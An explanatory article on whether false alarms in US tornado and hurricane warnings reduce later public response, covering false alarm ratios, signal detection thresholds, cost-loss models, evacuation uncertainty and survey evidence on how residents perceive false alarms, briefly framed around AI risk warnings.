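# The cry-wolf effect: do false alarms in hurricane and tornado warnings weaken later response, and what would that mean for AI risk warnings?

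## Storm warnings and the claim that false alarms teach people to ignore them

The cry-wolf effect, which some researchers call the false alarm effect, happens when people respond less to a warning because earlier ones proved false. It is named after Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who shouts "wolf" for fun until the villagers stop coming, and who then meets a real wolf. Storms are the standard modern example because most tornado warnings in the United States end without a tornado, and many people who flee a hurricane return to an undamaged house. People who warn of dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar worry, that if they raise an alarm and little happens, others may not listen next time. Storm forecasters can learn from decades of warnings that have been checked against what happened, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

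### Who issues the warnings, and what people should do

The National Weather Service, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issues the country's storm warnings. It has two main tornado alerts, which it defines for the public in *What is the difference between a Tornado Watch, a Tornado Warning and a Tornado Emergency?*

A tornado watch means that tornadoes are possible. The Storm Prediction Center, a national office, issues it for an area that usually covers many counties and sometimes several states. People under a watch should review their emergency plans and be ready to move.

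A tornado warning means that someone has seen a tornado or that radar indicates one. A local forecast office issues it, for an area roughly the size of a city or a small county. People there should go at once to an interior room on the lowest floor of a sturdy building and keep away from windows. Anyone in a mobile home or a vehicle has a harder job and must first reach the nearest substantial shelter. (The Weather Service also has a rarely used top level, the tornado emergency, for a violent tornado already on the ground.)

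Warnings are more common than watches. Ken Graham (2026) of the Weather Service, in a presentation to state emergency managers, counted 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, against 643 watches for tornadoes and severe thunderstorms combined. Warnings reach people through sirens, television, radio and phone alerts, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The National Weather Service's *Hurricane and Tropical Storm Watches, Warnings, Advisories and Outlooks* defines a hurricane watch as a notice that hurricane conditions, meaning sustained winds of at least 74 miles per hour, are possible in an area, and a hurricane warning as a notice that forecasters expect them. The National Hurricane Center issues the watch 48 hours, and the warning 36 hours, before it expects winds of tropical storm force, which begin at 39 miles per hour. The National Ocean Service's *What is the difference between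 a hurricane watch and a warning?* explains that the alerts are timed to these weaker winds because preparing becomes difficult once they arrive.

Local or state officials issue evacuation orders, so neither hurricane alert is itself an order to leave. The Weather Service tells people to go only if those officials say so. A needless evacuation therefore involves both a forecaster who expected the storm and an official who acted on the forecast, and residents who left might blame either.

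A needless hurricane evacuation can also be more disruptive than a false tornado warning, since it can mean days of lodging, fuel and lost work rather than the few minutes most people spend in a hallway or basement. But people deciding whether to evacuate have a day or two to follow the forecasts and see what their neighbors do. People under a tornado warning get about ten minutes' notice on average, which leaves time for little more than deciding whether to take shelter. So a finding about tornado sheltering may not hold for hurricane evacuation, and researchers have had to test the two separately.

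Notice of tornadoes may come earlier. In March 2025, forecasters using an experimental system alerted first responders in Missouri more than two hours before a strong tornado, according to *2025 In a Flash* (2025), the yearly report of NOAA's National Severe Storms Laboratory.

### How to count a false alarm

A false alarm is a warning after which the warned event did not happen in the warned place and time. We can measure how common false alarms are by sorting every occasion when a forecaster could have issued a warning by whether there was a warning and whether there was a tornado. Here is an invented season for one forecast office that watched 1,040 storms.

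| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 30 hits | 70 false alarms |
| **No warning** | 10 missed events | 930 correct silences |

Three ratios come out of this table:

- The false alarm ratio (FAR) is the share of all warnings that were false alarms: 70 / (70 + 30) = 70%.
- The probability of detection (POD) is the share of tornadoes that had a warning: 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%.
- The probability of false detection is the share of harmless storms that had a warning: 70 / (70 + 930) = 7%.

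People often confuse the false alarm ratio with the probability of false detection, and official wording has added to the confusion. An old Commerce Department list of performance measures, *Appendix B*, calls the tornado measure a "false alarm rate", and a conference paper by Kingfield spells out FAR the same way. In statistics, "false alarm rate" usually means the probability of false detection. In the invented season, the two measures are 70% and 7%, so a reader who confuses them is off by a factor of ten.

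If the office had watched another 9,000 feeble storms and correctly issued no warnings for them, the probability of false detection would drop to 0.7%, but the FAR, which counts only warnings, would still be 70%. The FAR is the relevant measure for the cry-wolf claim, since people hear the warnings and mostly never learn of the storms that forecasters were right not to warn about.

### The official record

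Hannah Barnes reported in a student paper that 75% of the tornado warnings issued in 2008 were false alarms, and that the figure had stayed nearly constant for twenty years. The Weather Service now has three goals: a false alarm ratio of at most 71%, a probability of detection of at least 72%, and a lead time (the notice people get before the tornado) of at least 13 minutes. It can therefore meet its goals in a year when seven in ten warnings are false. Forecasters accept this many false alarms because they cannot yet reliably tell which threatening storms will produce a tornado, and a tornado that strikes without a warning can kill people.

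In 2025 the Commerce Department's Inspector General published an outside review of this record by researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organization. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that since fiscal year 2011 the Weather Service had met its false alarm goal in nine years out of twelve. It had missed the other two goals throughout. The yearly figures in NOAA's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* fit that pattern:

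| Fiscal year | FAR (goal: at most 71%) | POD (goal: at least 72%) | Lead time (goal: at least 13 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 70% | 64% | 10 |
| 2020 | 69% | 63% | 9 |
| 2021 | 71% | 61% | 9 |
| 2022 | 66% | 63% | 10 |
| 2023 | 71% | 62% | 9 |

If the 2023 ratio also held in 2025, about 2,100 of that year's 3,014 tornado warnings were false alarms.

The official POD is calculated in finer detail than the one in the invented table. Since October 2007, when local offices stopped warning whole counties and began to outline the likely track of each storm, the Weather Service has divided every tornado's path into one-minute segments. The POD is the average share of those segments that fell inside a warning. Lead time is also an average over segments, with zero for any unwarned minute, so it can be positive even when the warning came after the tornado touched down. Bewley and colleagues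 describe a tornado near Dallas in December 2022 that was on the ground for 16 minutes. Forecasters issued the warning seven minutes after it touched down, so people at the start of the track had no notice, but the official lead time is 2.65 minutes.

NOAA attributes the poor detection and lead-time figures to much smaller warning areas and to better damage surveys, which now find the tracks of weak tornadoes that once went unrecorded. That is plausible, though convenient for the agency. The record looks better for the worst storms. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service has met its lead-time goal since 2008 for tornadoes rated EF3 or higher on the damage scale, which runs from EF0 to EF5. Only about 44 of some 1,400 tornadoes a year are rated that high.

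The national averages also hide large differences between places. IDA's *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025) reports that performance varies widely even among offices with similar numbers of tornadoes, and nobody has established why. This variation is useful for testing the cry-wolf claim, because people in some areas have lived with many more false alarms than people in others.

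### The claim as a chain

"False alarms make people ignore warnings, and so people die" sounds like one claim. It is really four, and each depends on the one before:

1. People notice that earlier warnings proved false.
2. They trust the forecasters less as a result.
3. At the next warning, fewer of them take protective action, such as sheltering or evacuating.
4. More of them die or suffer injuries.

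Any link in the chain from false alarm to injury can fail. A resident may sleep through the siren, or may hear that a tornado touched down two towns away and count the warning as correct, since the public defines false alarms more loosely than the Weather Service does. Someone who does notice a false alarm may accept it as a result of reasonable caution. Someone who has lost some trust in warnings may still go down to the basement, because the sky looks bad or because going takes so little effort. And a person who stays upstairs usually comes to no harm, since the tornado usually misses the house or never forms. In its reply to the evaluators, NOAA said that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone.

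False alarms reduce sheltering through lost trust only if people notice them, trust forecasters less as a result, and then stop sheltering, so the effect shrinks at each step. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 households with a long run of false alarms, if half notice them, a fifth of those lose trust, and a quarter of those stop sheltering, then 25 households change their behavior. A real effect on trust could therefore be almost undetectable in death statistics. People can also stop sheltering without losing trust. Someone may think highly of forecasters and still decide that a three-in-ten chance of the warning being right doesn't justify going to the basement. A survey about trust would miss this change.

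Different types of evidence therefore test different parts of the chain. A survey that finds lower trust in high-FAR areas supports the second link but doesn't test the third. A correlation between false alarms and deaths bears on the whole chain, but it can't show which link is responsible, or whether something else about the places with more false alarms explains the deaths.

The Weather Service scores its tornado warnings against the tornadoes that occur, but Bewley and colleagues found that it has no data on how the public responds to the warnings. Agency officials told the evaluators that they lacked the staff and resources to measure this formally.

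When NOAA explained why it was missing its false alarm target for fiscal 2005, it noted that better detection brings more false alarms with current methods. It also cited surveys of emergency managers and the media in which a higher FAR was "tolerable" if it came with longer lead times and better detection. This reasoning in effect assumes that more false alarms won't lead people to ignore warnings. The people surveyed handle warnings professionally, so their tolerance is weak evidence about whether a family will get out of bed for one.

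### A lie and a reasonable false alarm

The fable is a poor model of forecasting in one respect, because the boy knew there was no wolf. The villagers were right to conclude that he was dishonest, and their only mistake was to assume that a liar never tells the truth.

A forecaster who issues a false alarm has usually made a reasonable judgment on the available evidence. In the invented season, 30 of the 100 storms with a warning produced a tornado, compared with 10 of the 940 storms without one, or about 1%. A tornado was therefore about 28 times likelier in a storm with a warning, even though most warnings were false alarms. A resident who concluded from the 70 false alarms that the warnings were worthless would be wrong, and could die by ignoring the next one.

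The false alarm ratio (FAR) does not distinguish between the two cases. If the boy in the fable lies twice and then raises one real alarm, two of his three alarms are false, and his FAR of 67% would meet the Weather Service's goal.

The public may not draw this distinction, and the wording of the warnings does not make it easy. The Weather Service's public definition of a tornado warning uses the phrase "imminent danger to life and property" and gives no odds. Someone who has received seven such warnings and seen no tornado could reasonably feel misled, even though the forecasters were honest each time. Hurricane alerts at least separate "possible" from "expected". But "expected" refers to hurricane conditions *somewhere* in the warned area, so a hurricane warning can be correct while most of the people under it see only rain.

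## Why forecasters issue so many warnings that prove false

Forecasters can't reliably tell which storms will produce a tornado, so they must decide how much evidence is enough for a warning. In 2004 Harold Brooks of NOAA's National Severe Storms Laboratory described that decision with signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a real signal from noise. Brooks and Correia later used the theory in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018) to work out why US tornado warnings had changed.

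### Skill and threshold

Suppose a forecaster could boil down everything known about a storm (the radar, the state of the atmosphere, spotters' reports) to a single score for the weight of evidence. Storms that go on to produce a tornado tend to score higher than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version of the model, the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread. Two numbers then describe the whole warning system:

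- **D'** ("D-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. It measures skill. When D' is large the groups barely overlap and the forecaster's job is easy; when it is zero the evidence is worthless.
- **The warning threshold** is the score at which the forecaster issues a warning. A forecast office can change it overnight without learning anything new about tornadoes.

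In a hypothetical set of 1,000 suspicious storms, 100 produce tornadoes and D' is 1.2. Every score is relative to the average for the 900 harmless storms.

| Threshold | Hits | Missed events | False alarms | POD | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 73 | 27 | 247 | 73% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 66 | 34 | 191 | 66% | 74% |
| 1.2 | 50 | 50 | 104 | 50% | 67% |
| 2.0 | 21 | 79 | 20 | 21% | 49% |

The second row uses a threshold of 0.8. About 21% of a bell curve lies more than 0.8 standard deviations above its average, so 191 of the 900 harmless storms score above the threshold. The tornadic storms average 1.2, which is 0.4 above the threshold, so about 66% of them score above it.

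Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.2 prevents 87 false alarms but leaves 16 more tornadoes without a warning. The FAR falls by 7 percentage points and the POD by 16. Brooks (2020) generalizes this in lecture slides, stating that for rare events the POD is sensitive and the FAR is not. To limit false alarms to half of all warnings, a forecaster would need a threshold of about 2.0 and would miss four tornadoes in five.

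Only more skill improves both the detection rate and the false alarm ratio (FAR). If D' were 2.0 instead of 1.2, forecasters could catch the same 66 tornadoes with about 49 false alarms, for a FAR of 43%. With little skill, both can be bad. The Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025) found that in Canada in 2023 and 2024, only 36% of tornadoes had a warning, yet 81% of warnings were false alarms. Those figures are generous because they count warnings issued up to ten minutes after a tornado began. The project recommends issuing more warnings because it reasons that detection could rise a good deal without much change in the FAR.

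The weakest part of the model is the figure of 900 harmless storms. Nobody records how often forecasters rightly issue no warning, and Glahn (2005), in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, pointed out that Brooks's method depends on reducing the number of such cases to one that merely seems plausible. Brooks and Correia concede that their figure of one tornado for every ten storms considered is arbitrary, though they think the true share is unlikely to be as low as 5% or as high as 20%.

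D' depends heavily on the assumed share of storms that are tornadic. A POD of 66% and a FAR of 74% imply a D' of 1.2 if the share is 10%, but about 1.7 if it is 5% and only about 0.5 if it is 20%. D' is therefore not very useful as an absolute measure of skill. Raising the warning threshold still lowers the POD more than the FAR, though. If forecasters raise it until the POD is 50%, the POD falls about one and a half times as much as the FAR when 5% of storms are assumed to be tornadic, and nearly seven times as much when 20% are.

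Real radar readings overlap in the same way. Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, a student research project, tried out fixed thresholds on storms from 2018. They used an algorithm that estimates a storm's chance of producing a tornado. Warning at 30% would have caught about 80% of the tornadoes, with roughly 60% false alarms. Warning at 40% would have caught about 60% of them, and the FAR would have improved only slightly. When they used rotation speed instead and set the bar at 45 knots, detection dropped to about 20% and still some 60% of the warnings would have been false. (The test drew on storms that forecasters had already put under a warning, so these ratios are not comparable with the national ones.)

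Some "false alarms" may also be tornadoes that nobody saw. Holiday and colleagues sorted the 2,010 tornado warnings from 2018 by population. The share that proved correct was highest, at close to 40%, in the most densely populated third of warnings, and generally low in sparsely populated areas. One likely reason is that weak tornadoes there often go unseen and have little to damage, so the official FAR probably overstates how often forecasters were wrong.

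### The change after Joplin

Forecasters warned in advance of 26% of tornadoes in 1986 and 70% in 2011. Brooks and Correia trace part of the rise to better skill, probably from the Doppler radars that the Weather Service installed in the early 1990s. Another part came in the late 1990s, when forecasters seem to have lowered their threshold for issuing a warning. Detection rose steeply while the false alarm ratio hardly changed, as the model predicts.

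In May 2011 a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri. Some residents had been slow to take shelter, and calls for fewer false alarms followed. From 2012 the record changes abruptly:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning in advance | 70% (2011) | 50% (2016) |
| Tornadoes that never had a warning | 21% (2011) | 36% (2016) |
| Average lead time, where the warning came in advance | 18.8 minutes (1986–2011) | 15.6 minutes (2012–2016) |

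The false alarm ratio (FAR) also fell, but only about half as much as detection. On a plot of hits against false detections, the later years lie on the same curve of constant D' as the years just before, but further toward the end where forecasters warn less readily. Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters had become no worse at telling which storms would produce tornadoes and were requiring more evidence before issuing a warning.

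They checked the obvious alternative explanations. A different mix of strong and weak tornadoes accounts for less than a tenth of the drop in detection. Warnings tend to be more accurate during big outbreaks, and the later period had fewer of them, which should have raised the FAR, but it fell. The most persuasive check is a comparison with severe thunderstorm warnings. The same forecasters issue those but were under no pressure to cut false alarms in them, and performance showed little or no change in 2012.

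The losses fell mainly on the weakest tornadoes, rated EF0 and EF1. That fits a higher warning threshold, since the storms that produce them presumably give the least evidence and are closest to the threshold. But lead times shrank by about the same amount for tornadoes of every strength.

Forecasters also shortened their typical warning from 45 minutes to 30. This alone probably led to some missed tornadoes, because a shorter warning is more likely to expire before a tornado forms. Brooks and Correia think the threshold mattered more.

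This explanation is inferred from the warnings themselves, an approach Brooks and Correia compare to archaeology, and they call the new emphasis on false alarms "apparent". The people Bewley and colleagues interviewed acknowledged the decline, but the researchers could not determine its cause. Still, the thunderstorm comparison is hard to explain without a new emphasis on false alarms. If the inference is right, the cry-wolf claim has already shaped policy, and forecasters accepted more missed tornadoes to issue fewer false alarms.

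To judge by the official figures for 2019 to 2023, which are calculated differently, neither detection nor lead time has recovered since.

### Missed tornadoes in 2026

By 2026 the complaints were about missed alerts rather than false alarms. Four tornadoes struck southwest Michigan on March 6, killing four people and injuring more than 20. The Weather Service had issued no tornado watch, and Michigan's two senators wrote to its director to ask why, according to the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin, Peters Press National Weather Service for Answers* (2026).

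One evening in April, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City, though that afternoon's forecast had given no chance of any. Dineen (2026), in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season*, reports that missed or late weather balloon launches that morning may have contributed, and that staff shortages may have caused the launch problems. More than 1,000 NOAA employees left or lost their jobs in 2025. A Weather Service spokesperson replied that its model performance "shows no evidence of degradation", which doesn't directly address forecasters or balloons. Morris (2026), in *Kansas and Missouri are surprised by tornadoes after weather service cuts*, counted two outbreaks in the first half of the year that surprised forecasters.

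On June 4 a tornado formed in Riley County, Kansas, where forecasters had put that day's risk at 2%. The Weather Service had issued neither a watch nor an advance warning. JC Post's *NWS explains lack of advance warning before Riley Co. tornado* (2026) reports that a blown fuse also disabled the county's sirens, and that only residents who phoned in sightings warned people further along the path. Nobody was hurt. The Weather Service explained that such tornadoes spin up quickly and that forecasters sometimes rely more on spotters than on radar.

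Most of these complaints concern watches and daily forecasts, which come hours ahead and have their own thresholds. In October, warnings drew criticism too. After storms in the Southwest, the former NOAA meteorologist Gerard (2026), in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, pointed to a tornado near San Mateo, New Mexico, that had no warning although radar clearly showed flying debris. A higher threshold can't easily explain the missed warning, because flying debris is about as strong as radar evidence gets and should meet any sensible threshold. The lapse looks like one of skill or attention.

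Gerard thinks the problem began well before the staff cuts, when managers came to regard tornado warnings as a solved problem. He recalls colleagues saying in meetings that "we don't have a requirement to improve tornado warnings". He wants specialists to issue the warnings instead of generalists spread over 122 local offices. In signal detection terms, he wants a larger D', whereas the critics of 2011 got a higher threshold. His evidence is a run of bad days chosen because they were bad, so it can't show whether the national detection rate has fallen again.

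### How many false alarms a sensible person would accept

Whether a FAR of 70% is too high depends on what a false alarm costs compared with a missed event. The standard way to compare them is the cost-loss rule. If protective action costs *C* and would avoid a loss of *L* from an event with probability *p*, then doing nothing costs *pL* on average, while acting costs *C* whatever happens, so acting is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *C/L*.

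*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's villagers. If six of them each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, running up the hill costs $60. If a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The cost is 10% of the loss, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. If he is usually only that sure, up to 90% of his shouts will be false alarms, and the villagers should still come every time, though in the fable they gave up after two or three.

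The same ratio sets the best threshold in the tornado example, because each score corresponds to a probability. With one tornadic storm in ten, the odds of a tornado at score *x* are (1/9) × exp(*D'x* − *D'*²/2). A score of 0.6 means a 10% chance of a tornado, so 0.6 is the best threshold for someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, and 77% of the resulting warnings are false alarms. If acting on a warning costs 1 unit and an unwarned tornado costs 10, the 1,000 storms cost about 594 units with the threshold at 0.6, 601 at 0.8 and 654 at 1.2. Without warnings, they would cost 1,000.

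A score of 0.8 corresponds to a 12% chance of a tornado, and a score of 1.2 to a 19% chance. Forecasters who raise their warning threshold from 0.8 to 1.2 act as if the burden of sheltering, relative to the harm it prevents, had grown by about half. Nobody chose either threshold by weighing the two. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that estimates how much harm false alarms and missed tornadoes do.

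A warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area, so the chance that a particular house is hit is much lower than the chance that the warning is correct. Suppose a warning has a 30% chance of being correct, and a tornado that does touch down hits one in 200 houses in the area. Each house then has a 0.15% chance of being hit. Spending fifteen minutes in the basement is still worthwhile if being hit without shelter carries a serious risk of death. The case for sheltering is less clear for a family in a mobile home who would have to drive through hail to reach a shelter.

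### If false alarms do put people off

The rule so far assumes that everyone who hears a warning acts on it. Roulston and Smith instead assume that only a share *q* of people comply. The average cost is then *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL* with a warning and *pL* without one, so warning reduces the cost by *q*(*pL* − *C*). If *q* is fixed, this benefit is smaller than under full compliance, but it is still positive whenever *p* exceeds *C/L*. Forecasters who know that half the public never listens therefore have no reason to warn less often.

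The best threshold moves only if warning more often makes people comply less. In their first version, Roulston and Smith suppose that *q* equals the threshold, so that 10% of people comply if forecasters warn at a 10% probability and 60% comply if they wait for 60%. They also suppose that all forecast probabilities from 0 to 1 come up equally often. Writing *c* for *C/L*, the cheapest threshold is then

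[2*c* + √(4*c*² − 6*c* + 3)] / 3

For very small *c* this comes to 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule would have forecasters warn even when danger is very unlikely. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and that public intolerance of false alarms is one possible justification.

It is a costly situation all the same. With a ratio of 0.1, their formulas give these average costs, as a share of the loss that the event would cause:

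| Situation | Threshold | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | none | 50% |
| Everyone complies | 10% | about 10% |
| Compliance depends on the threshold | 10% | 46% |
| Compliance depends on the threshold | 59% | 33% |

Raising the threshold recovers only about a third of what the public's intolerance has thrown away.

Confident forecasts of dangerous weather are rare, so an even spread of probabilities is unrealistic, and the model's second version makes high probabilities less common. It also adds a parameter, λ (lambda), for the strength of the cry-wolf effect, and sets *q*, the share of people who comply, equal to the warning threshold raised to the power λ. At λ = 0, everyone complies. At λ = 0.2, about 40% comply if forecasters warn at a 1% probability, and 79% if they warn at 30%. At λ = 3, only about a fifth comply even if forecasters wait for a 60% probability.

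Holding back warnings helps most when people are moderately intolerant of false alarms. If acting costs 1% of the loss, confident forecasts are common and λ is about 0.2, the best warning threshold is about 30%, and using it cuts the average cost by more than half. Where confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant, the saving is under 5%, because the public responds only to near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can almost never give. Tornadoes are closer to this case. If λ is near zero, raising the threshold only does harm.

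No data on real people went into any of this. Roulston and Smith say that the link between threshold and compliance is "poorly understood", and they add that it may depend on recent false alarms or on what the neighbors do. The model is useful for showing how strong the effect must be before it justifies fewer warnings. The worked example gives a rough test. At a threshold of 0.8, 66 of 100 tornadoes have a warning, and at 1.2 only 50 do. For the stricter threshold to get as many endangered people into shelter, the share who respond must rise by nearly a third, say from 60% to 79%, and it must do so because the FAR fell from 74% to 67%. That is a lot to ask of seven percentage points that most residents would have trouble noticing. (Fewer warnings also save people the trouble of sheltering for nothing, which counts for something.)

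Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters publish probabilities and let each user decide, since a yes-or-no warning relies on a guess about everyone's costs and patience with false alarms. Bolton and Katok (2018), summarizing earlier experiments in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, report that people decide better with probabilities than with a single best guess, but not as well as they could.

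### Clearing a coast that the hurricane then spares

Officials who order hurricane evacuations face the same choice between errors, but they must also allow time for people to leave. A large coastal city can take two or three days to empty, so they have to give the order while the storm is far away and its track is uncertain.

The National Hurricane Center draws that uncertainty as a cone around the forecast track, made up of circles that should contain the storm's center two times in three. Kim and Bickel (2008), in *Roads or Radar*, reproduce the sizes for 2007. They also suggest a simple way to turn them into a chance of being hit, which is to treat landfall points as a bell curve around the forecast, with the circle's radius as the standard deviation. For a city lying exactly on the forecast track, that gives:

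| Hours before arrival | Radius of the circle | Chance that the center passes within 50 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 206 miles | 19% |
| 48 | 143 miles | 27% |
| 24 | 79 miles | 47% |
| 12 | 45 miles | 73% |

So even when the forecast pointed straight at the city, an evacuation order three days out would have been unnecessary about four times in five. The circles have shrunk since 2007 as forecasts have improved. Officials also can't limit themselves to cities on the forecast line, because a third of storms end up outside the circle and a city well off to one side still faces a real risk.

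Regnier's *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008) models storm movement using the tracks of past Atlantic hurricanes. If officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that does strike, then with typical evacuation times at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places more than 90%. Even an official with perfect judgment would have these rates, because they result from how storms move and how fast traffic moves.

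Kim and Bickel observe that more than about 30 hours ahead, it is usually difficult to tell the storms that will strike a city from those that will miss it. The difference becomes clearer as the storm approaches, so an official who can wait gets a more accurate forecast. A tornado forecaster with ten minutes to act mostly can't wait. Regnier estimated that cutting the decision time for major population centers from 72 hours to 48 would save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, found that for forecasts from 2014 to 2018, each six-hour reduction in decision time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10% in some regions.

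Faster evacuation can also provide those hours. A city that can evacuate in two days can wait a day longer to decide than one that needs three, so Kim and Bickel weigh spending on evacuation routes against spending on better forecasts. They expect a mix of the two to work best.

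## What people notice as a false alarm, and what it does to their trust

When Roulston and Smith made compliance depend on the warning threshold, they in effect assumed that people know roughly how often warnings prove false. Residents have few ways to find out. The Weather Service sends a tornado warning to everyone in the area, but it has no procedure for telling the same people afterwards that no tornado came, or why, as Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) point out in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. It doesn't publicize each area's false alarm ratio either. People have to judge from what they saw and what the neighbors said, and they have few warnings to go on. In Lim, Liu and Egnoto's survey of the Southeast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), the average respondent lived in a county with about 13 tornado warnings in five years.

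### What people mean by a false alarm

Trainor's team telephoned 804 households after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, finishing each round of calls within a month of the event. They asked, "Could you please describe what a false alarm is?" and sorted the answers into six groups:

| What the respondent described | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable warning that did not come true | 41.1% | "weathermen aren't perfect" |
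| A warning without just cause | 35.2% | "they lied to us" |
| No meaningful answer | 8.5% | "couldn't say" |
| A siren test or a malfunction | 6.8% | a forecaster "hit a wrong button" |
| Nothing happened, with no reason given | 6.1% | "didn't happen" |
| False alarms do not exist | 2.3% | "there really is no such thing" |

These answers come from a half-hour landline survey with an 11% response rate. Two-thirds of the respondents were women, and 31% were over 65.

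About three in four volunteered an opinion on whether the warning had been reasonable. So most people do distinguish Aesop's boy, who lied, from a forecaster who issued a reasonable warning that turned out to be wrong. Trainor and colleagues find the 35% "quite alarming", because people who think of false alarms as baseless or dishonest may come to distrust whoever issues them.

That reads a lot into a definition. The interviewers asked what a false alarm is, and someone can define it as a baseless warning while believing the local forecasters never issue one. The 35% also includes people who described honest mistakes, such as a spotter wrongly thinking there was a tornado.

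### Close calls

The Weather Service scores every tornado warning as either right or wrong, with no credit for a tornado just outside the warned place or time. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) objected to this scoring in *False alarms and close calls*. The official false alarm ratio for 2003 was 76%, and the agency wanted to reduce it to 70% by 2010.

Suppose a tornado touches down four minutes after a warning expires, or on time but a mile outside the warned area. Officially, the forecaster has made two errors, a false alarm and a missed event. A resident who heard the siren and then saw the damage on the news would probably say the forecaster got it nearly right. Barnes and colleagues argue that the official false alarm ratio therefore misstates both the number of real false alarms and the forecasters' skill, and they propose a scheme that gives credit for close calls. They also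 question the conventional wisdom that false alarms make people less willing to respond.

The difference could be large. In the invented season from the first section, 70 of 100 warnings were false alarms. If residents counted 20 of those 70 as correct because they were close calls, the false alarm ratio they experienced would be 50%.

But residents can also be stricter than the Weather Service about what counts as a false alarm. Lim and colleagues cite interviews by Donner and others in three southern states, where people counted a watch, warning or siren as a false alarm if there was no clear sign of a tornado. By that standard even a watch can be a false alarm, although it means only that tornadoes are possible. Trainor and colleagues suspect that some people also don't count a tornado that hits another community, even one inside the warned area. Someone who counts only tornadoes near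 home will have a lifetime false alarm ratio close to 100%.

So the false alarm ratio the public perceives could be well below or well above the official one. Trainor and colleagues concede they don't know which situations their respondents would call hits and which misses.

### How often people think warnings prove false

Trainor's interviewers also asked respondents how frequent false alarms were in their area, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent). Almost 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had a recorded false alarm ratio above 50%.

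The timing of the survey calls may explain part of this. The team looked for events likely to have produced a tornado, and 14 of the 17 had. Only 72 of the 804 respondents were called after a clear false alarm. People whose county has just had a real tornado probably aren't thinking much about past false alarms, and Trainor and colleagues acknowledge that a recent event may have affected the answers.

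In the summer of 2016, Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys, not tied to a recent storm, of about 4,100 adults in 12 southeastern states. A quarter of them lived in mobile homes. The researchers used zip codes to look up each person's county false-alarm record for the previous five years. Half of the respondents rated how frequent false alarms were in their area from 0 to 100, and the average was 39. The recorded false-alarm ratios for respondents' counties averaged 87 to 88%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning had been a false alarm. In Jauernic and Van Den Broeke's survey of Nebraska undergraduates, the average guess was 45%.

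The figures of 39 and 87 measure different things. Lim and colleagues asked how "frequent" false alarms were, while the recorded ratio is the share of warnings that proved false. Someone whose county has two or three warnings a year, all of them false, could sensibly answer that false alarms are infrequent. Part of the apparent ignorance may therefore come from the question's wording.

A fairer test is whether people in counties with worse records give higher answers, whatever the scale means to them. In the Southeast they did not. The correlation between the recorded ratio and people's answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, was 0.013 in one pair of surveys and 0.009 in the other. Trainor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.075, so the county's record accounts for about half a percent of the variation in people's ratings. The correlation was no longer statistically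 significant once they allowed for other characteristics of the respondents.

This doesn't quite prove that people notice nothing. Most of the southeastern counties had false-alarm ratios near the top of the range, so respondents had little difference to notice, and a ratio calculated from a dozen warnings varies a lot by chance. With samples of this size, the southeastern results are compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.06, but a much stronger one looks unlikely, at least for this measure of the record.

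Lim and colleagues have another result that suggests caution about these ratings. They asked people how accurate tornado alerts were, and the average answer was about 65 out of 100. The average accuracy and false alarm ratings add up to roughly 100, as they should if accuracy is the reverse of false alarms. But across individuals the two ratings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.03 instead of the strongly negative ones you would expect. Lim and colleagues conclude that people think of accuracy and false alarms as separate topics. Many respondents may also have had no settled view and picked a number somewhere in the middle. The answers were very spread out, which fits either explanation.

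How people define a false alarm may also affect how common they think false alarms are. In Trainor's simple correlations, people who defined false alarms as unjustified warnings rated them as more frequent, and people who defined them as reasonable mistakes rated them as less frequent. Both correlations were weak, at around 0.15. In the fuller analysis, the first relationship reversed, which Trainor and colleagues call counterintuitive. The reversal may be an artifact of how the software coded the answers. The other yes-or-no rows in the same table give the effect of a "no" (no children, no family plan). If the row for unjustified warnings does too, the two analyses agree.

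### Feelings and intentions after a false alarm

People who notice a false alarm don't necessarily resent it. Lim and colleagues asked people how often they felt each of 17 emotions during a tornado warning and after a warning had proved false. On a five-point scale, relief was 1.6 points higher and gratitude 1.4 points higher after a false alarm than during a warning, while fear, uneasiness and anxiety were each more than a point lower. Anger, contempt and disgust hardly differed.

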